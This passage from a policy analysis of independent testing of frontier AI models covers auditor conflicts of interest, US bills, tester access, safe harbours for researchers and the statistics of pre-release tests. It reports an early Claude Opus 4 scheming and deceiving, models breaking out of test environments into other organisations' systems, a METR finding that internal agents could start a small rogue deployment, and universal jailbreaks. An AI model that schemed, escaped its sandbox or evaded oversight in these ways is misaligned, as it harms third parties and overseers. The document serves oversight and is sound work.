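Gujarat's clearest lesson for AI is that auditors did not report honestly while the plants chose and paid them, even though auditors had to be certified, could stay with a plant only for a limited time, and could lose their licences. The AI bills rely heavily on similar safeguards. Gujarat's remedy is harder to copy.

Auditors and recheckers in Gujarat measured pollution with the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a bad audit. Two honest teams testing the same AI model, however, can get very different results because one worked harder to elicit the model's capabilities. If the regulator based pay on agreement with a second team, a tester that found a real danger could lose money because the second team missed it. Paying testers for accuracy would be safer on questions with a definite answer,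 such as whether a reported cyberattack works or whether the developer ran a test on the version it released.

Random assignment also requires more than one qualified tester, and it works better with many. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With only three qualified AI testers, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of being assigned any one of them, and could try to stay on good terms with all three. Random assignment would still keep its main benefit, that a tester's workload doesn't depend on its findings, as long as the developer could not remove a tester from the pool.

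A yearly draw would also waste a lot of work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI tester has to learn a developer's code, records and safeguards, so a fixed term of perhaps three years would make more sense. The contract should not let the developer end the term early because it dislikes a report.

The colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat never audited the type of plant they rechecked. AI testers who checked each other's work would be competitors with a shared interest in lenient checks, so government staff or university laboratories would be better placed to repeat their work. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects they found might fade over a longer period if recheckers began colluding with auditors.

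A market with few testing firms could help in one respect, because a large, well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without oversight.

### Company audits before and after Enron

Their example is finance, where accountants have faced the same conflict for much longer. In February 2001, Arthur Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. It estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and decided that it could manage the risks of the company's business practices, according to documents described by Fox News (2015). At the odds in the invented example, honesty would cost an auditor with that yearly fee $200 million.

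After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, or *Public Law 107–204* (2002). The accounting profession had largely policed itself until the Act put firms that audit public companies under a new oversight board. The board can revoke a firm's registration, and can fine it up to $15 million per violation for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct. In the invented example, a $15 million fine alone would outweigh the $4 million cost of honesty only if the board caught more than about 27% of false reports. The threat of losing its registration would give a firm with many clients a much stronger reason to be careful.

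The Act and the rules under it also limit personal ties. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. An auditor must wait one year before becoming an executive or senior financial officer at the client, according to an auditing textbook on Pressbooks.

Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, though they now do so through a committee of directors instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, testified in favour of making auditors rotate. Congress ordered a study of rotating whole firms but did not require firms to rotate. A partner has to stop auditing a client after five years, but the firm that decides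 the partner's pay and promotion would still like to keep that client for another twenty.

Credit ratings give some direct evidence that payment by the client affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

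### Choice and payment under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would not remove the $4 million problem. For the yearly compliance audit, it adds a ban on result-based pay to the ban on shared financial interests. These sensible rules would prevent bonuses for clean reports and keep an audit firm from owning shares in its client. But a developer that disliked this year's report could still hire another auditor next year, which is how the tester in the example loses its money.

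The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, but it is unclear whether it applies to each person who works there. Auditors who used to work for a developer may still own its shares. The audit report would have to disclose such conflicts, but the auditor could still take part. A stricter rule would require these auditors to sell their shares or stay off that developer's audits. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so many would have to stay off the audits.

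The bill would give licensed verifiers a more important job but fewer protections. Each very large developer would hire its own verifier. The bill does not extend the ban on result-based pay to verifiers, and it leaves the under secretary to write regulations on conflicts of interest. It also sets no limit on how long a verifier can serve one developer, no waiting period before the verifier's staff can join that developer, and no rule against dismissing a verifier after a bad report.

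One provision would make it harder for a developer to suppress unfavorable findings by requiring the verifier to send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer could not see the finished report first and ask for changes, though it could still apply pressure while the verifier was drafting the report.

The under secretary could fix part of this by regulation. The rules could ban paying verifiers based on their results, require contracts to last several years, and require the government's approval before a developer dismisses a verifier. They could also require lead assessors to rotate, which is more practical than rotating firms when there are so few firms. A limit on the share of income from any one client would be harder to apply, because a verifier with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each.

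Making assessors wait a year before joining a developer they had assessed would reduce their temptation to please a future employer. It would also deter some specialists who take a lower salary at a testing firm in the hope of moving to a developer later. Testing firms could pay departing assessors during the wait. California legislators dropped a 12-month rule of this kind before passing their auditor bill.

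Assigning verifiers at random would probably require an act of Congress. Under the bill, the developer "shall retain" a verifier, so a regulation that took away the developer's choice might not survive in court. Congress could change the clause so that the under secretary picks a licensed verifier at random and the developer pays a set fee.

### Should people be able to sue a verifier?

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The one exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", so a company that lost a billion dollars of property could recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that protects suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and it excludes carelessness. Victims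 would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not demand the verifier's documents until the court had dealt with any early request to dismiss the case.

The protection does not cover the firms that do the yearly compliance audits. It also seems to let a developer sue its verifier for leaking secrets, even though a verifier could rarely be sued for missing a danger.

There is a good case for giving testers some immunity from lawsuits. A testing firm that earns a few million dollars a year could not pay for a catastrophe, and insurers would struggle to price the risk with no record of past losses. Without protection, careful firms and universities might stay out of the market and leave the work to firms with little to lose. Those that entered might fill their reports with warnings to protect themselves. Victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and has far more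 money.

Lawsuits might also deter less lying than expected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false report adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, with damages of $1 billion. Lying then costs the verifier $1 million on average, less than the $4 million it saves. If the verifier is worth only $20 million, it cannot lose more than that, and the average cost falls to $20,000.

But near-complete immunity leaves very little else to discourage a false report. The Act forbids verifiers to knowingly misstate or omit important facts, but it fines only developers for breaking the verification rules. Criminal law against lying to federal officials would probably still apply, though prosecutors would have to prove intent. The main threat is the loss of a licence. In the example, each client is worth $10 million over five years, so a 10% chance of losing the licence outweighs the $4 million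 only if the verifier has more than four such clients. A new firm with one large client has the most reason to give in.

The bill would make verifiers answer to the under secretary but hardly ever to the people harmed, although Fathom praised it for creating verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Congress could keep the protection for honest mistakes and remove it for deliberate or reckless misconduct, with damages capped at a level that firms can insure. It could also fine verifiers for false reports even if no disaster follows, because a regulator can detect a false report by repeating the work.

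### Where the money could come from

A levy on developers comes closest to Gujarat's central pool. Each developer would pay according to its size, and the oversight body would pay the testers at set rates. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would not pay for any testing. A very large developer spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A levy of, for example, 0.1% on that minimum would raise about $3.3 million a year. Six such developers would together pay about $20 million a year, twice the federal centre's current budget.

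Somebody still has to set the rates, and Gujarat shows the risk of paying auditors less than an audit costs. Developers would have an interest in lobbying for low rates, so the law should require the oversight body to base them on the cost of doing the tests properly. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, a levy on public companies funds the oversight board, but each company still pays for its own audit. Copying that would protect the regulator's independence but not the testers'.

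Donations can let a tester operate without money from the companies it tests. Fathom, which campaigns for verifiers but does not test models, takes money from philanthropists and refuses it from corporations, including frontier developers. A testing group could adopt the same policy. But donors can stop giving, they may have strong views about how dangerous AI is, and some may own shares in a developer. Testers that rely on donations should at least publish who gives them money and how much.

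Free computing credits are easier to overlook. Running a model thousands of times is expensive, so free credits from a developer are a valuable gift to a tester, and the developer can reduce them after an unwelcome report. If the law required developers to give every approved tester the same credits, or if the levy paid for them, testers would not have to treat them as a favour.

A tester funded by the government depends on elected politicians instead of the developer. The federal centre's small budget and its informal reports to a White House office show how that can go wrong. A multi-year grant would make it harder for an administration to punish a tester for one result. Government money would be most useful for the rechecks, which no developer has a reason to pay for and which Gujarat left out when it had to run the system itself.

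## Giving testers access to models and records

A tester that is independent of the developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if it has too little access. Most outside testers have had roughly the same access as a paying customer. Lawmakers who want better evidence have to decide what else developers must let testers see, and how to protect the developers' confidential information.

### What each kind of access can show

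Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The tester asks the public product, which refuses to answer. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the question. The tester can report that the safeguards worked against the prompts it tried, but not how much the model could help someone who got past them.

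Testing a version with fewer safeguards helps to tell these explanations apart. Some developers lend testers a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse, and let them switch off the filters. If this version also fails, lack of ability is the likelier explanation. Testers may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can show that a poor answer was really a refusal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call all of this "black-box" access, because the tester still sees only what the model writes. They note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

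"Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal signals. A model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and picking one. Suppose it gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see the probabilities can feed in the dangerous answer, multiply the probabilities of its successive words, and get the one-in-10,000 figure from a single run. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so the tester still has to guess what a dangerous answer would look like.

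Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the tester chooses. A short round of fine-tuning may bring out an ability that prompting did not, giving a better estimate of the worst case.

With "white-box" access, a tester can see and change all of the model's internal calculations. The tester can look for internal patterns that go with lying, or alter the model's internal state and watch how the model behaves. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed commercial model as of January 2026, so the evidence for white-box testing comes from models that anyone can download. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and give testers white-box access through an interface.

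Even complete access to one model doesn't show a tester what the rest of the company is doing. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate test can mislead even if nothing changes afterwards. The company may use a riskier model internally than the one it submitted. It may also secure its training computers less well than its product, so that a thief could take the weights and run the model without safeguards. To find such problems, an auditor needs release checklists, incident reports, logs of computer use, and interviews with staff.

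More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A full description of the training data probably won't expose a backdoor, and a tester with only a week will not get through thousands of pages of records. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less.

### Four levels of assurance

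Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how far readers can rely on the conclusions. The claims in this table follow their examples.

| Level | Time and access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company does in practice what its documents describe |
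| 2, moderate | Months; some internal signals, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | The auditor got the same results when it repeated the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules for this model | The company has no hidden models or training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; the internals of every model, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips |
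| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it tried to cheat | The company has not used a trick that no inspector has thought of |

The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers may well mistake a higher level for a better grade.

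The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. When the paper came out in January 2026, level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was not feasible.

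One obstacle is compute accounting, which means checking that a company's records show how all its chips were used. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips would have 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. If its records covered 8.5 million, the auditor would have to find out whether the other 500,000 were idle or used for a model the company hadn't disclosed. At the lower levels, auditors mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

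In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. This access allowed METR to reach conclusions that tests of public products could not have supported. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

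But the companies gave this access voluntarily, and any of the four could have left the pilot without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it challenged.

### Legal rights of access

The two main bills would require companies to give access that they now give voluntarily. S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, is stronger on access to the model itself, because the Secretary of Energy could demand its code, training data and weights. The bill does not mention internal company records or interviews, though the secretary could ask for any information "necessary to carry out the program", which might include records. Private testers would get no right of access of their own.

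The senators also don't say how the department should protect what it collects. If the department stored the weights of every leading model in one place, a break-in there could do more damage than one at any single company. Congress could reduce the risk by telling the department to inspect weights on the developer's premises where possible, and by setting a security standard for any copies it takes.

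The FRONTIER Act would place stronger obligations on the developer. Compliance auditors and licensed verifiers would be entitled to timely access to records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for their work, and the developer could not redact anything relevant. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Act doesn't specifically mention model weights, so a verifier that wanted white-box access would have to show that its assessment required it.

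Developers could place tighter restrictions on auditors than on verifiers. They could stop an auditor from copying documents, removing them or even taking notes. These restrictions would have to serve a purpose such as protecting trade secrets or national security, but they would not have to be proportionate. Restrictions on a verifier would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. The report would also go directly to the under secretary, so the developer could not hide such a limit.

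An auditor would have to describe the information it reviewed, but not any information it requested and did not receive. Congress could add both of the verifier's safeguards to the auditor's clause. The verifier's clause also needs to change, because it allows restrictions only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A record of how a model helped with a pathogen might be neither, and the developer should be able to stop a verifier from taking it away.

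Neither type of tester would have a quick way to settle a dispute about access. A verifier could refer a refusal to the Attorney General, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the six months between reports. Brundage and colleagues want rapid independent mediation. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, counting the missing evidence against a company that refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already follow a similar practice, and it would work well here because a developer would gain little by withholding an embarrassing document.

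In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to give outside testers "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least black-box access before release, including access to model versions with fewer safeguards and to their chains of thought. They acknowledge that others could read it differently.

### Protecting secrets without blocking the test

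Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving testers access. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies. A tester who sees a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and one who has spent weeks attacking the filters knows how to defeat them. A firm that tests for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) adds that outsiders sometimes cannot repeat a developer's test exactly, because it depends on technology that the developer can't safely share.

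Other industries have dealt with similar problems. For remote work, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and give each tester a temporary account that shows only what they need and records what they do. For sensitive documents, it can provide a reading room, an escort and a monitored laptop. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", people who see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. Developers can also screen testers' staff. Export controls may prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

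Testers also take precautions against leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip, could hide the model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

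A developer can use most of these measures to obstruct a test. Suppose a tester has 20 working days. The developer takes five days to clear the tester's staff, three to set up accounts, and two to answer each of three requests for documents. If the tester cannot work during these delays, it has six days left for testing. The developer has not refused any request, and it can explain each delay as ordinary caution.

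Other restrictions weaken the evidence. An auditor who may not copy a table of results cannot recheck the arithmetic later or defend a finding that the company disputes. If an escort is in the room, an employee is less likely to admit to cutting corners. Access logs show the developer which files the auditor has opened, and therefore what the auditor suspects. A developer that can see the test questions can train its next model to answer them, which is why Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can neither watch nor influence.

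An oversight body could allow the security measures but limit how much they hinder testing. It could count the testing period only from when the tester's access works, and let auditors keep notes in a locked file on the developer's premises, where they and the regulator could consult it. Interviews could take place in private, and someone other than the developer could hold the access logs unless a leak was suspected. The body should also see a list of every request the developer refused or delayed, because a pattern of small delays is hard to spot from a single test.

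### Researchers nobody has appointed

An academic or journalist with no contract has access only to the public product, and can lose that access too. The senators' 2023 framework included a commitment to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models, but S. 2938 does not.

In early 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that exposes flaws, such as getting past a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and gave no warning or explanation.

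Some researchers responded by studying milder problems, or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's contributors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. It also leaves out people who were too worried to start such research. Companies' terms may have changed since. OpenAI widened its protections for researchers after reading an early draft, though the paper still describes their scope as ambiguous.

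A company could also sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not help someone who tests a model for racial bias or dangerous medical advice. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law needs to explicitly cover this kind of testing.

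### Safe harbours and the risk of misuse

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend these researchers' accounts, or would restore them after a fair appeal. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time. Neither promise would protect anyone from prosecution, so a researcher who made a model generate illegal images would still need the government to provide protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to policymakers, arguing that the implicit threat of a ban discourages safety research.

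In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs schemes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published standard terms that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop reports that the terms also cover AI safety research and other research on unintended behaviour. They protect researchers only if the company whose system is being tested has adopted them.

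Developers worry that a criminal caught misusing a model would claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later review of what the person actually did, so illegal or reckless use would not be protected. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which covers ordinary security research, similarly excludes work done for extortion and uses common practice in the field to settle disputes about good faith.

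Judging testers afterwards is reasonable when the worst result is an offensive picture. Advance approval makes more sense for the most dangerous subjects, such as attempts to extract instructions for growing a pathogen, because the harm may come before the review. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities and non-profits could approve researchers and answer for any misuse traced to their accounts. Companies might pick only friendly institutions as partners, so somebody else should choose at least some of them.

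### A standard way to report flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. In ordinary software, researchers report a weakness privately and give the company time to fix it, usually 90 days, before they publish. AI has had no settled procedure like this. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that his own procedure was to write a paper and post it online. He also said that when a flaw affects a model that other companies build on, it is unclear which of them to contact.

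At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. It combines fuller documentation of each model with automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. Such a process is needed more for AI than for most software, because people can disagree about whether a biased answer is a flaw. A useful report would include the model version, the prompts, and how often the problem occurs. It should also reach every developer whose models might share the flaw, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's.

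Existing reporting channels are narrower. OpenAI invites reports of security flaws and pays for some of them, but a model can give dangerous advice without having a security flaw. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially to the under secretary, who would have to review developers' reports but not the public's. A new way past a model's safeguards would usually not count as such an incident until someone used it to cause a catastrophe.

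## Testing a model before release

Even with good access, a tester has to turn a general worry about a model into a result that could change the developer's decision to release it. The usual procedure is to define the risk, agree on exactly which model to test, write down the method, get the model to perform as well as it can, grade the results, repeat the important tests and report how uncertain the results are. A developer can do this alone, but an independent tester makes it harder for the developer to adjust the steps to get the answer it wants.

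### From a worry to a test

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and work through long tasks by itself, and officials worry that criminals could use it to break into company networks. Testers could ask whether the agent can break into a network with ordinary commercial defences for someone with no hacking skills. That is more useful than asking whether it "helps with cyberattacks", which is too vague to test because any model that can explain what a firewall does helps a little.

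The developer and the tester also have to decide which result would change the release. They might agree that if the agent breaks into at least half of 100 practice networks, the developer will hold it back until its safeguards pass a separate test. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same two stages in developers' safety frameworks, which assess what a model can do and then, if it crosses a threshold, assess its safeguards. Both sides should settle the threshold before testing starts, because a team that has already seen a score of 52% can easily find reasons to prefer a limit of 60%.

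An independent tester can object to a threshold that no model is likely to reach and check that the test measures the right thing. Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player looks for text hidden on a deliberately vulnerable computer. The forum warns that these may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real system. A test can also be so easy that every model passes it, or so hard that a dangerous model fails. The forum finds these reviews most valuable while the developer can still change the test.

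Next, the two sides agree on exactly what they are testing, because a change to the model's weights, or to the instructions, tools and filters around it, can change the result. Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test an early version. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice in its system card for the model and released a later version. Apollo's test of the early version could not have shown whether the later one was safe, whatever its result.

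A tester can partly solve this problem by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and comparing it with the fingerprint of the released model. If the developer has trained the model further, the tester can repeat a sample of the tests on the final version, and repeat the rest if the scores have changed.

Both sides should also agree on a test plan before they see any results. The plan should set the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the agent may use, the scoring rules and the point at which testing stops. Without a plan, a developer can keep testing until it gets a result it likes. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time. A run of 300 requests has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A developer that does 10 such runs and reports only the best has about a 40% chance of reporting no failures.

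Independent testers can prevent this by filing the plan with the oversight body and reporting every planned run. They can also write new tasks and keep them secret from the developer. Testers should still explore beyond the plan, because nobody can list every danger in advance, but they should label those results as exploratory.

### Getting the best out of the model

A dangerous model can look harmless if testers elicit its capabilities poorly, so elicitation deserves much of the testing time. If the developer permits it, testers start with a version that has fewer safeguards.

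One successful break-in proves that the agent can do it, but a failed attempt proves only that this much effort was not enough, so the tester should record the effort and check whether more of it still helps. Suppose the agent gets into 20 of the 100 practice networks after two days of work by the testers, 34 after five days and 45 after ten. The score is below the agreed 50 but still rising, so the tester should not report that the agent lacks the ability. That conclusion would be much better supported if another week of work added only one or two networks.

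The developer's staff know their model better than outside testers do, but the outsiders may know more about how criminals operate. It makes sense for the developer to give the outsiders its best prompts and tools and let them try to improve on these.

Testers have to contain an agent before they give it hacking tools. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Outside testers can have incidents too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions one during the institute's own testing.

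It is easy to check whether an agent retrieved a secret file, but harder to judge whether a plan for an attack would have worked. Graders should not know which score the developer needs, which is easier to arrange when they work for someone other than the developer. They also need help when there are many records to read. At ten minutes per record, one person needs 50 hours to read 300 records and 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to read 30,000.

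Testers often use another AI model to grade the outputs, and this grader can miss failures. To estimate how many it misses, testers can mix known failures in with the outputs and count how many it catches. If it catches only half, the true failure rate is probably about twice the measured one.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent did cross the threshold, so the developer added safeguards. A tester then sends it 300 dangerous requests, and it refuses them all. Its failure rate is evidently low, but it may not be zero.

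If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 4.9%. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore show no failures in 300 trials less than one time in 20, so a tester who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit. The 95% confidence means that the method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

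A failure-rate limit of 1% may be low enough for rude answers but too high for cyberattacks, because an attacker can keep trying. The last column of this table gives the chance that someone who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once, if the true failure rate equals the limit.

| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
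|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | almost certain |
| 300 | about 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester would need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and they often are not. A tester might reach 300 by writing 30 requests and sending each one 10 times. If the model's answer depends mostly on the request, the repeats add little information. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 10 repeats and r at 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent trials,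 and the limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. With r at 1, they count as 30, and the limit is about 10%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot work out r from those results, since every trial had the same outcome. It is safer to write more requests and repeat each one fewer times.

The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Three hundred short questions in English are weak evidence of how the model will respond to someone who writes in another language, splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces, or keeps pressing for an afternoon. Attackers also look for a request that works, then share and reuse it, rather than picking requests at random. A single known trick can therefore work nearly every time even when the average failure rate is tiny. To estimate the risk from determined attackers, testers need to try to defeat the safeguards and report how long it took.

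Uncertainty matters just as much for scores near a threshold. If the agent gets into 44 of 100 practice networks, the 95% range for its true success rate is roughly 34% to 54%, which includes the agreed limit of 50%. With the same success rate on 400 networks, the range narrows to about 39% to 49%, so the tester can say with more confidence that this version, with this much elicitation, is below the limit.

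The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. For example, they can change the setting that controls how random the model's answers are and check whether the score stays the same. Repeating all the tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and the answers may not match exactly because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

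The final report should give the model version, the number of trials and failures, the range of uncertainty, the effort put into elicitation and the uses nobody tested. An outsider can check whether the developer's conclusion follows from these facts. The forum lists common reasoning errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, picking only the favourable results, and assuming attackers will not try simple tricks.

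### Who tests models now

Few outside tests that the public can see come close to this procedure. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of the better examples. METR had access to the model for a few weeks before release and could read its reasoning. It estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95% range of about one hour to four and a half. METR judged this too low for the catastrophic risks it was considering. Because the report gave the range, readers could check whether that judgement would still hold if the true figure were at the top of it.

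METR's 2026 pilot with four companies also covered internal models. Apollo Research focuses more narrowly on scheming, and its advice on Claude Opus 4 was unusual for being both blunt and public.

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems over about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its most useful measurements is how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. Several hours is still very little time for a criminal group, and the testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

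Much less is known about current testing in the United States. The federal centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, no longer publishes its reports. The White House's voluntary framework covers tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. When the White House announced the framework, it withheld the text and did not disclose the measurements or the starting date, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A developer could truthfully announce that its model had been through federal testing, and customers would not know what the testing involved.

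The industry may also set up its own tester. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who compared the proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Such a body could give every developer the same tests, which would make scores easier to compare. It would need rules to keep its largest members from choosing the tests or setting the pass marks.

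### The September 2026 accord

The broadest current American promise of outside checks is the accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes the four layers of controls in the two-page text. In December the companies agreed on dates for these controls, and Stan lists the dates.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
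|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release; keep them from hacking other systems | Plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
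| Outside checks | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls have to cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An outside auditor has to assess the controls, but a company could meet that promise with an auditor who reads its procedures and never tests a model. None of the four layers requires a company to wait for the auditor's conclusion before releasing a model. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord.

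The standard for the audit may also be too lenient. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model designed to be good at programming can meet that standard and still be very useful to a criminal. The auditors should therefore also assess whether the developer set the right safety limits.

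Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text leaves open making the measures law later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord could become much more useful if they used those meetings to agree on testing periods, access and a format for reporting uncertainty. For now, readers can learn little about any particular model from a statement that a company complies with the accord.

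### Too little time

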